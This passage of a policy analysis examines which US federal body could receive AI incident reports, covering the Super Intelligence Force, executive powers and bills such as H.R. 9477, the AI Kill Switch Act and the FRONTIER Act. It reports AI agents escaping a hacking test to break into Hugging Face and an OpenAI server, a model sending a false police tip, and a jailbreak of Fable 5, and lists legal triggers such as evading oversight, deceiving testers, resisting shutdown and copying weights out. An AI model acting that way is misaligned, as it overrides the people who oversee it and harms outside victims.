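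The force divided up the work at its first official meeting, also on 15 October. Michael took on the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took on the accord. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan cites Bloomberg as reporting that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

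### What the force has told developers

Days before that meeting, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the force had declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents. In mid-October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. But a company trying to comply would not know which incidents to report, which office to call, or whether "immediately" means after the event or after its discovery. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was discovered 72 days after it was sent.

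In a television interview on 17 October, reported by MeriTalk, Clayton went further and called a timely and comprehensive process for reporting incidents a central priority. He cited the visa applications to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting, and said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He also wanted companies to talk candidly with the government, without officials holding back the companies' work. These aims conflict somewhat, because people are usually less candid with a police officer than with an adviser.

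The most detailed federal guidance so far is the set of voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits or oversight its operator put in place. This applies even if the incident affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want reports of near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

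The definition is much broader than California's. The agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI server, which staff discovered on 5 July, would probably count as a control incident. Cal OES did not require a report even of the later break-in at Hugging Face. Under the practices, developers should also preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot easily alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. An investigator would learn far more from a company that had taken these steps than from the short statement California requires.

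The practices exclude incidents caused mainly by an outsider, such as "prompt injection" attacks, which hide instructions in material an agent reads. They would also exclude the Fable 5 bypass, although Michael's system is supposed to cover jailbreaks. Until the administration joins the two efforts, a developer could have to use one channel to report agents that misbehave on their own and another to report agents that someone tricked. In the first hours of an incident, its staff may not know whether someone tricked the agent.

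By early December there was no public sign of a portal, interim guidance from the force or a draft executive order on reporting. On 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The force also discussed easing infrastructure operators' legal fears about disclosing attacks, but CNA does not mention similar protection for developers.

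The Justice Department has created its own point of contact with the force. A memorandum of 13 October, announced on 5 November, set up a Super Intelligence Task Force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force coordinates investigations and will write guidance on prosecutions. A developer's report to the White House could quickly reach an FBI agent through it.

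State officials may be less comfortable with the Justice Department's group because it also takes over the work of an earlier task force that the department created to challenge state AI laws in court. A DIGIT employee who forwarded a report to Washington might be helping the group that could sue New York over the law requiring that report.

### Whether existing law is enough

Trump has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, according to ETV Bharat. Clayton similarly said of developers whose AI products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." On this view, the government mainly needs to enforce existing laws.

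The argument is strong when a person uses a model to commit a crime, because laws against hacking, fraud, espionage and making weapons apply whether or not the criminal used AI. The argument is weaker when an agent acts on its own, because prosecutors may have nobody to charge. Victims could still sue the developer for negligence, and the FTC could investigate its security claims.

All of these remedies depend on someone discovering the incident. Without Anthropic's call, at least two of the organisations its models broke into would not have known to complain to the police or hire a lawyer. Existing law may reach most of the harm AI systems cause, but it mostly covers what the government can do after it learns about an incident.

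### What a president could order without Congress

Trump could get quite far towards creating a reporting channel with powers Congress has already given him, though each power covers only some developers.

| Power | What it could produce | Whom it would bind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to agencies | One contact point and deadlines for passing on reports | Federal officials | Places no duty on developers |
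| Contract terms | Incident reports and access to evidence | Companies that sell to the government | A company can turn down the contract |
| Export controls | Reports as a condition of a licence | Developers that need a licence | Doubtful reach over models that customers use remotely |
| Defense Production Act | Answers to demands for information | Companies whose work bears on national defence | Needs a defence purpose and renewal by Congress |

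#### Orders to agencies

An order to agencies would be the easiest to issue and might do the most good. Trump could tell CISA to staff a telephone line around the clock and pass every AI incident report to the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce Department within 24 hours. He could also tell those agencies which of them leads on stolen model weights and which on pathogens. None of this would require a new statute, and state officials would know whom to call to report an incident.

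The order could not override laws that restrict sharing, such as grand jury secrecy or the Trade Secrets Act. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation authorises the release of trade secrets only if it rests on power that Congress granted. A careful order would therefore tell the receiving office to get a company's written consent to share its report when the company files it.

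#### Contracts

The government is also an important customer. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the War Department, has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI's parent company SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. An order could require such contracts to oblige suppliers to report any loss of control or theft of weights within 72 hours. A supplier that knowingly certified false compliance to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

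Anthropic and Meta signed the accord but are not among the eight, so a clause limited to these agreements would miss two of the leading developers. A rule for all federal contractors would reach further, but it might not survive court review. President Biden used a law on efficient government purchasing to require many contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and several federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the requirement. A reporting clause is more closely connected to the product the government is buying than the vaccine requirement was. It would be easier to defend if it covered only the models that agencies use than if it covered everything a supplier does in its laboratories.

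#### Export controls

The June letter to Anthropic showed how much pressure an export restriction can put on a developer. The Commerce Department could restrict a model and then grant licences on condition that the developer reports serious incidents. Anthropic made a similar promise when Lutnick lifted the controls.

Reports obtained this way would be fairly well protected from public records requests, because the Export Control Reform Act generally bars disclosure of licence applications and related information, and material covered by that bar is exempt under FOIA. But the channel would depend on the disputed theory that remote use of a model counts as an export. The government would also have to restrict a product first, which is a drastic step to take just to be notified of incidents.

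#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act comes closest to a general duty to report. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies, a power the Commerce Department has long used to survey defence industries. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The act protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential.

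Biden relied on this power for his 2023 reporting rule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalised it. Trump would have to adapt the rule to cover incidents and explain why he was reviving a legal method he abandoned on his first day back in office. He would also have to defend imposing a continuing duty to report under a law written for mobilising industry. The power would lapse if Congress stopped renewing that part of the act.

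Even combined, these powers would leave gaps. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model from a laboratory with no federal contracts and only American customers, a new contact point could receive the laboratory's report, but no contract clause or licence condition would require the laboratory to make one. Only an order under the Defense Production Act might require it.

### What needs an act of Congress

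In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The same principle would stop Trump from ordering every developer to report incidents and fining those that did not. The force's demand for immediate disclosure is therefore a request with an implied threat. After June, companies have good reason to take the threat seriously, but they cannot know in advance what the government would do if they failed to report an incident.

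The president also cannot keep a report out of court. CIRCIA can do so because Congress wrote that protection into the statute. An executive order could tell federal prosecutors not to use reports, but it would not bind a shareholder suing in California or a state attorney general.

Trump cannot create a new FOIA exemption, but he can have reports sent to a White House body that only advises the president, which the act does not cover. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a task force of senior officials, led by the vice president, that had advised President Reagan on regulation. Reports that went only to the Super Intelligence Force might have the same protection. But if the force could not give orders, it would have to share its reports with agencies that can, and FOIA would cover the copies in those agencies' files. If the force gained powers of its own,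 a court might treat it as an agency too.

The next president can cancel whatever Trump orders. The reporting duty Biden imposed lasted less than 15 months. A company deciding in 2027 whether to spend money on a reporting system would have to guess whether anyone would still want the reports in 2029.

### An intelligence chief as the recipient

Clayton has an advantage over every other candidate because the law generally gives the Director of National Intelligence access to national intelligence that any federal agency collects. If a developer reported that someone had copied its weights, his staff, unlike Cal OES, could check whether the NSA had seen the same group attack others or whether a foreign laboratory had suddenly started offering a very similar model, and could produce an unclassified warning for other developers.

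His office could also make a stronger case for secrecy than most agencies. The law requires him to protect intelligence sources and methods, and courts accept that duty as a ground for withholding documents under FOIA. The duty might cover a report that revealed how the government had learned of a theft, but it would be hard to apply to a report about incomplete visa forms.

Clayton also has useful experience. ETV Bharat notes that he led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies disclose bad news to investors, and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, but that he has no background in the technology industry. Kupor's personnel office could help him hire people with that background if the force lasts long enough to need them.

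Clayton's office is badly placed to act inside the United States. It coordinates intelligence agencies and does not make arrests or regulate companies. Congress banned the CIA from police work and internal security in 1947, partly because it did not want a secret police. Some senators want a similar limit on Clayton's post, Director of National Intelligence. S. 4615, a Senate bill introduced in 2026, has a section headed "No police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Another section would repeal various intelligence offices and centres, so his office might have fewer people to read the reports.

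Public trust is a bigger problem, because a report about misuse may include a user's conversations. Americans might reasonably object to an AI company sending those to an intelligence office, even when the user has done something alarming. A 1981 executive order makes intelligence agencies follow special rules when collecting information about Americans, including most American companies. The rules allow collection with consent, so a developer could volunteer information about itself, but it could not consent for its customers. Foreign customers would also have doubts about buying from a company that reports to American intelligence.

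The developers have another reason to hesitate. Ferguson's FTC is investigating several of them, so a company's admission to the force could reach the head of the agency investigating it. Michael's department buys AI from some of them and might hold an embarrassing report against a bidder. The four leaders could promise to keep those roles separate, but a company would have little way to check.

Sending reports to a civilian agency first would avoid much of this. CISA could take the report, remove any customer names it did not need, and send the rest to Clayton's staff when a foreign government might be involved. He would still get the report about the stolen weights that afternoon. A report about a faulty medical agent would go to health officials, and no intelligence agency would need to read it.

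## Narrow bills that would name a federal recipient

Congress could name a civilian recipient in a statute, which the next president could not cancel alone. Several members have introduced bills that would do this without creating a wider system of AI regulation. The bill most focused on incident reports is H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. It would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce.

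### Which models Commerce would cover

H.R. 9477 would give the Commerce Department 180 days after the bill became law to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Commerce would give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, and the bill sets no computing threshold. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model until it crossed the risk threshold would also have to report.

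A test based on capability could cover smaller models that California's law may miss, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The drawback is delay, because nobody would have to report until Commerce finished its rule, and the bill has no default threshold in case the department is late. CISA's rule under CIRCIA is already more than a year overdue. If Commerce listed models by name, a new model might also reach customers before the department added it.

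### What developers would report

H.R. 9477 lists seven kinds of "reportable activity":

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its testers, resist shutdown or get unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of model weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure;
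- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety;
- capabilities that could give people material help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- near misses, in which one of these events was likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it;
- anything else related to serious harm that Commerce adds by regulation.

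None of the listed activities has to involve an injury or a financial loss. The developer in the earlier example, which confirmed on 7 December that spies had copied its weights, would have to tell Commerce by 14 December.

H.R. 9477 would also have produced an early warning about OpenAI's agents if it had been in force and had covered the model. OpenAI staff saw an agent reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, so a report would have been due by about 2 June, more than five weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill excludes behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act in production. OpenAI would have struggled to rely on this exclusion because its hacking tests were not designed to make agents leave the test environment.

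The list covers ordinary accidents less well. If a hospital's AI agent misread a chart and ordered a fatal dose without evading any controls, the developer would probably not have to report it unless Commerce had added such cases.

Reports about capabilities could also crowd out more urgent ones. Anthropic would arguably have had to report the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once it had measured them, even before release. As other developers caught up, Commerce would receive a similar report about nearly every new model. CAISI's staff could use this information, but a report of stolen weights would be harder to find among the test results.

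The AI research category may be too narrow. People almost always give models instructions, so a developer that told a model to automate its research could argue that the model had not acted "when unprompted". *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes this category as evidence that a model can "autonomously" speed up the development of more powerful systems, a standard that is easier to apply.

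### Deadlines and penalties

The seven days would begin when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable activity has occurred. Commerce would have to set a shorter deadline of its choosing for imminent or continuing risks. The developer would have to describe any suspected attacker, the weakness involved and the safeguard that failed, as far as it knew them. It would also have to send updates, which California and New York leave optional.

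Commerce could subpoena records and witnesses to check whether a company had complied. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that filed ten days late could owe up to $20 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

Commerce could use these powers to make a company produce a missing report, but H.R. 9477 gives it no new power to order a repair or withdraw a model. The bill also provides no money for staff to read the reports.

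If a report involved an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber, including the Speaker, and the chairs of six committees covering commerce, science, energy and intelligence. The list omits the chairs of the homeland security and armed services committees, which oversee CISA and the Pentagon.

### Permission to share a report

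Commerce "may" share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Those agencies would have to follow the same limits on disclosure and use. But the bill would neither require Commerce to share a report nor set a deadline for doing so. The Speaker of the House would be guaranteed 48-hour notice of an imminent danger, while the FBI's access would depend on whether the Commerce secretary decided to share the report.

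CIRCIA would fill part of the gap once its final rule takes effect, because Commerce would have 24 hours to send CISA any report of a cyber incident, such as hackers stealing model weights. But health officials would still have to wait for Commerce to tell them about a model that could teach a novice to grow a pathogen.

H.R. 9477 would still be better than relying on states to forward reports. Commerce, unlike Cal OES, can ask CAISI to examine a model, restrict the model's export, or raise the matter with the rest of the Cabinet. A short amendment requiring Commerce to send urgent reports to named agencies within 24 hours would fix most of the remaining weakness. The bill's required procedures for protecting sensitive information could also cover those copies.

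### What others may do with a report

The bill's protections are meant to encourage companies to be candid. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it, and plaintiffs could not demand it in discovery. The same protection would cover material the company created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The reports would also be exempt from FOIA and state public-records laws.

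H.R. 9477 has three exceptions to the limits on use:

- any agency may use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety;
- Commerce may use it to enforce the reporting duty;
- a developer remains liable for the underlying incident if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently.

Suppose engineers emailed their managers in March to warn that too many people could reach the model weights, and an insider copied them in June. If the report had no legal protection, the company's lawyers would want to leave the March warning out. Commerce would then learn about the theft but not about a mistake that other developers might be making. Protecting the report would reduce the company's risk in including the warning. A plaintiff could still demand the March emails, because the company didn't write them for the report.

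The loss of accountability would be greatest for regulators. Suppose the same company had told customers that only a few people could access the weights. The FTC might have a good deception case, and the report might be its clearest evidence. But the FTC could not use the report against the company. It would have to find the March emails another way, and it might not be able to explain why it was looking for them.

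Even if an agency investigates separately, there could be a dispute over whether its investigation began with an incident report. Courts have faced a similar problem with witnesses who testify under immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who later charge such a witness must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. In 1990, a federal appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair, partly because other witnesses might have drawn on his immunised testimony to Congress. H.R. 9477 doesn't specify who would have to prove that an investigation was independent of a report. Agencies could reduce the risk of such disputes by keeping the staff who read incident reports apart from the staff who bring cases.

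The national security exception is broad enough to weaken the ban on regulation. Most of the reportable activities involve a risk to security or safety by definition, so Commerce could often claim to be responding to such a risk. It could probably use a report to justify another export-control letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic in June. CIRCIA has a stronger ban on regulating a company based solely on its report.

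Some exception is necessary, since a recipient that could not act on a warning would be little use. But a sudden shutdown may be worse for a developer than a lawsuit. A better compromise would let Commerce act on a report only through proportionate orders that the company could quickly appeal. Plaintiffs and agencies pursuing unrelated violations still could not use the report.

State reports would also weaken the protection. Unlike the broader FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9477 has no clause displacing state reporting laws, so a developer might file a protected report with Commerce and an unprotected one about the same incident with California. A plaintiff could demand the California report, so the company's lawyers would still have a reason to keep both short.

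The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill from November 2026, would protect companies at a later stage, when incidents are investigated. It would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not make anyone liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A majority of its members would have to approve each investigation. The board might suit an inquiry into something like the Hugging Face attack, but it would first have to learn of the incident from someone else.

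### Energy, Homeland Security and the Pentagon

Other members of Congress have proposed three different departments to receive reports. Their bills would give the government more power over some developers than H.R. 9477 would, but each would leave out important incidents.

#### The Energy Department

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers could not release a model without complying. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

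The programme would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control or a foreign adversary using a model as a weapon. But the bill would not create a standing system for reporting incidents that have happened. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told lawmakers that testing before release was not enough and urged them to add adverse-event reporting, which would let the government learn as the technology changed.

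The Energy Department has suitable expertise, since its national laboratories study nuclear weapons and run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. It could stop an unsafe release, but it might never learn that customers had found a way past a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

#### Homeland Security

Moran has also backed a bill that names a different recipient. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, he and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require companies to report to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the secretary would write the rules through the director of CISA.

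The duty would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to report when a system resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal nobody intended. They would also have to report unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

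These triggers leave out the theft of weights by a human intruder. They also exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Asianet Newsable, the sponsors cited as a reason for the bill that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment. Yet OpenAI could argue that the whole attack took place during a structured test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents reached the public internet. A clearer definition would settle the question in advance.

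The bill's main strength is the power it would give the secretary after a report. If the secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, he could order the company to suspend accounts, cut off users or shut the system down. He would first have to consult the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, and CISA would check that it had obeyed. Disobedience could cost the company $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

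The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would be refused automatically if the secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered. The company could also appeal to a federal court. This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, although the secretary could act only after an incident, not on a credible risk alone.

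The Kill Switch Act would protect companies' reports less than H.R. 9477 would. It exempts the reports from public-records laws but doesn't bar their use in court or by regulators, and it has no rule on sending them to the FBI or other agencies. If Congress passed both of Moran's bills unchanged, a developer that lost control of a model might have to report to Commerce within seven days and to Homeland Security within 15.

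#### The Pentagon

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. The bill would work through military contracts. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that it would cover companies that have, or are seeking, at least $100 million in defence contracts involving AI. A covered company must also have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

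Suppliers would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that presented an acute national security risk. The Pentagon would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. When bidding for work, suppliers would also report known or suspected theft, sabotage and espionage affecting their models, and they would recertify that information at least every 90 days. The Pentagon could therefore learn of a theft through these updates even if the company had decided the risk was not acute enough to report within 72 hours.

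The contract thresholds could leave out developers such as Anthropic, which is not part of the Pentagon's May agreements. A supplier that built its product on Claude might be covered, but it couldn't report a theft that Anthropic had not told it about.

S. 5601's notification system grew out of Gillibrand's June bill, which has a better rule for sharing reports. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Secretary of Defense to send each report to several offices, including Cyber Command and the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. Contractors would also have to state whether they had told any other federal agency, which would help officials recognise two reports of the same event.

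The same bill would send reports to the officer in charge of the company's contract. A developer would know that reporting an incident might affect its next contract, and the bill does not prohibit using reports in that decision. The initial recipient would be the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who is also designing the Super Intelligence Force's reporting system.

| Bill | Recipient | What triggers a report | Deadline | Onward sharing | Power to act |
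|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 | Commerce Department | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, weight theft, near misses | 7 days | Optional to agencies; 48 hours to congressional leaders for imminent risks | Enforce reporting; existing export controls |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Loss of control, concealment, resistance to shutdown, or major unintended harm | 15 days | No sharing rule; two officials consulted before an order | Order restrictions or a shutdown |
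| S. 5601 | Pentagon | Acute national security risk reported by a large AI supplier | 72 hours | Armed services committees within 7 days | Contract decisions |
| Gillibrand's June bill | Pentagon | Theft, foreign interference, tampering, dangerous model behaviour | 72 hours, or 7 days for vulnerabilities and model behaviour | Required, including to the NSA's AI centre and Cyber Command | Contract decisions |
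| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Energy Department | None; mandatory testing instead | None | Annual updates to Congress | Block release; fines |

### The year-end defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, so members often try to attach smaller proposals to it. Section 1501 of a subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

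A proposed incident reporting programme would cover AI within the Defense Department. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that an incident would include an AI system operating outside approved guardrails or foreseeably causing unintended harm. Military personnel, civilian employees and contractors could make protected reports. The programme would probably not cover a theft from a developer's separate commercial system or an AI agent's break-in at another company.

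The draft would protect a person who reported in good faith from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", but the Pentagon could still act on other grounds. Wiley noted that the draft did not make clear who would have to report.

Banks has described a separate provision in the defence bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Representative Ronny Jackson filed a related amendment in the House in June that would create only voluntary guidance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) expressly lets contractors ignore its recommendations and does not require them to report.

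The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate had not taken up its own version by mid-November. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that it would include an AI reporting clause. Even if section 1501 survived as drafted, most incidents at frontier developers would still have no federal recipient.

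### What happens in January

Every bill in the table, like the defence bill, will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu said on television in August that the Kill Switch Act needed to pass "this year", according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it will get a new number and have to go through committee again.

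Lieu, Blumenthal and Gillibrand are Democrats and will be in the new majority. Moran will be in the minority and introduced H.R. 9477 without a co-sponsor, so he will probably need a Democratic partner to advance the bill.

He may find one in the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November. Moran chairs it with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to help write and advance AI bills.

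The caucus also offers to act as a rapid-response body. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one, members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess the cause and advise Congress. This could get lawmakers answers faster than Casar got them when he asked OpenAI for its logs.

A developer that filed incident reports with the caucus would be taking a risk. A caucus is an informal group of members of Congress and cannot issue subpoenas, order a company to act or promise that a report will stay confidential. FOIA doesn't apply to Congress, but a member could read a company's report aloud on the House floor, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. The caucus could still call the FBI, as any member of Congress or company executive can.

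## The FRONTIER Act and the fight over preempting state law

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a federal recipient for incident reports and stop states from requiring such reports themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would also add a federal recipient, but it would leave state reporting laws alone.

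A federal law preempts state law when it displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. The bill as introduced sets a ceiling. In November Trahan proposed changing it to a floor, and as of early December Obernolte was not known to have agreed.

### Reporting to a new under secretary

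The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports, write the rules and license the outside organisations that check the largest developers.

Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The computing threshold is the same as California's. A report would give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The under secretary could require more information by regulation, which Cal OES cannot do. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

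Theft of model weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, and so would loss of control of a model. OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so under this rule its report would have been due by 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company could argue that an agent that went beyond its limits during a hacking test was still under its control. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said the escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from Representative Lori Trahan's office.

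The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The bill would therefore not cover smaller models even if they became as dangerous as today's largest ones.

If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over it. That could be the FBI, or the city police if a medical AI agent malfunctioned in one hospital. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, so a company's lawyers could argue that an urgent incident has to be reported only to law enforcement, not to the under secretary. The sponsors probably meant developers to report to both. On the narrower reading, Commerce might not be told that a model was helping someone release a pathogen, even though it would be told about a minor loss of control.

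### Who else would see a report

The bill does not require anyone to pass incident reports to the FBI, CISA, the NSA or health officials, though it does require sharing other documents. Developers would have to send redacted audit reports to the U.S. Attorney General as well as to the under secretary, and four congressional committees would get a copy of every emergency order within three days. For incident reports, the under secretary would only have to review them and limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". An FBI agent might qualify, but the bill would leave it to Commerce to contact the FBI.

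CIRCIA's 24-hour sharing rule, once in force, would take reports of stolen weights to CISA, but not much else on the bill's list.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers file with the under secretary, along with the largest companies' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Currently, reports may go the other way, from a state office to the federal government.

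The bill sets no deadline for sending copies through this reverse channel, and the opt-in depends on regulations that the under secretary "may" write. Only attorneys general could opt in, so Cal OES and New York's DIGIT would have to rely on their states' attorneys general to pass reports on. A report that went only to the police would not reach the states through this channel.

An attorney general who opted in could also sue developers for penalties, although the federal government could put such a suit on hold by bringing its own. Developers would therefore be reporting to officials who might use the reports in court. The bill lets companies report "confidentially", but unlike Moran's bill it doesn't keep reports out of evidence or stop regulators from relying on them. Its only FOIA exemption covers the outside organisations' assessments, so an incident report would have to qualify as confidential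 business information to be exempt, as would a report forwarded by California. The promise of confidentiality should help a report qualify. Copies held by a state would fall under that state's public-records law.

### What Commerce could do with a report

After a critical safety incident, the bill would let the under secretary require a "very large" developer to undergo a new assessment by a licensed outside organisation with access to its records, staff and systems. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

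The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. The developer could ask for a hearing, but until the secretary issued a final order, it could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

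The FRONTIER Act would bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, but it might not have prevented that letter, because he justified it by the risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models.

An emergency order would be of limited use after a theft. It binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, and foreign spies would ignore it. The secretary could probably restrict work on any servers the intruders could still reach, until the developer had secured them. Commerce would have to use its existing controls on chip exports to make the stolen model harder to run.

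### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

Obernolte and Trahan had published a first version, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It ran to nearly 300 pages and covered topics ranging from workforce statistics to data centre cooling. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, shows how much the reporting design changed in seven weeks.

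| | June draft | H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | CAISI, within 24 hours | Law enforcement, within 24 hours |
| Copies for states | Attorneys general may opt in | Attorneys general may opt in |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Money | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027 to 2029 | None for handling reports |
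| State laws displaced | Those specifically targeting the development of AI models | Developer duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| How long | Three years | No end date |

Some of these changes improved the federal channel. The deadline is now as short as New York's, and the emergency powers are new. But the June draft would have given the job to an existing office with technical staff and raised that office's budget to ten times its current level. According to LawAI, that draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a quasi-regulatory role. H.R. 9925 doesn't mention CAISI. Under the bill, the under secretary could charge large developers registration fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the register.

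Most criticism of the June draft concerned its effect on state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, warning that the technology industry would use the three-year freeze to get state measures struck down in court. The sponsors then narrowed preemption to three subjects but removed the time limit. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, now backs the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

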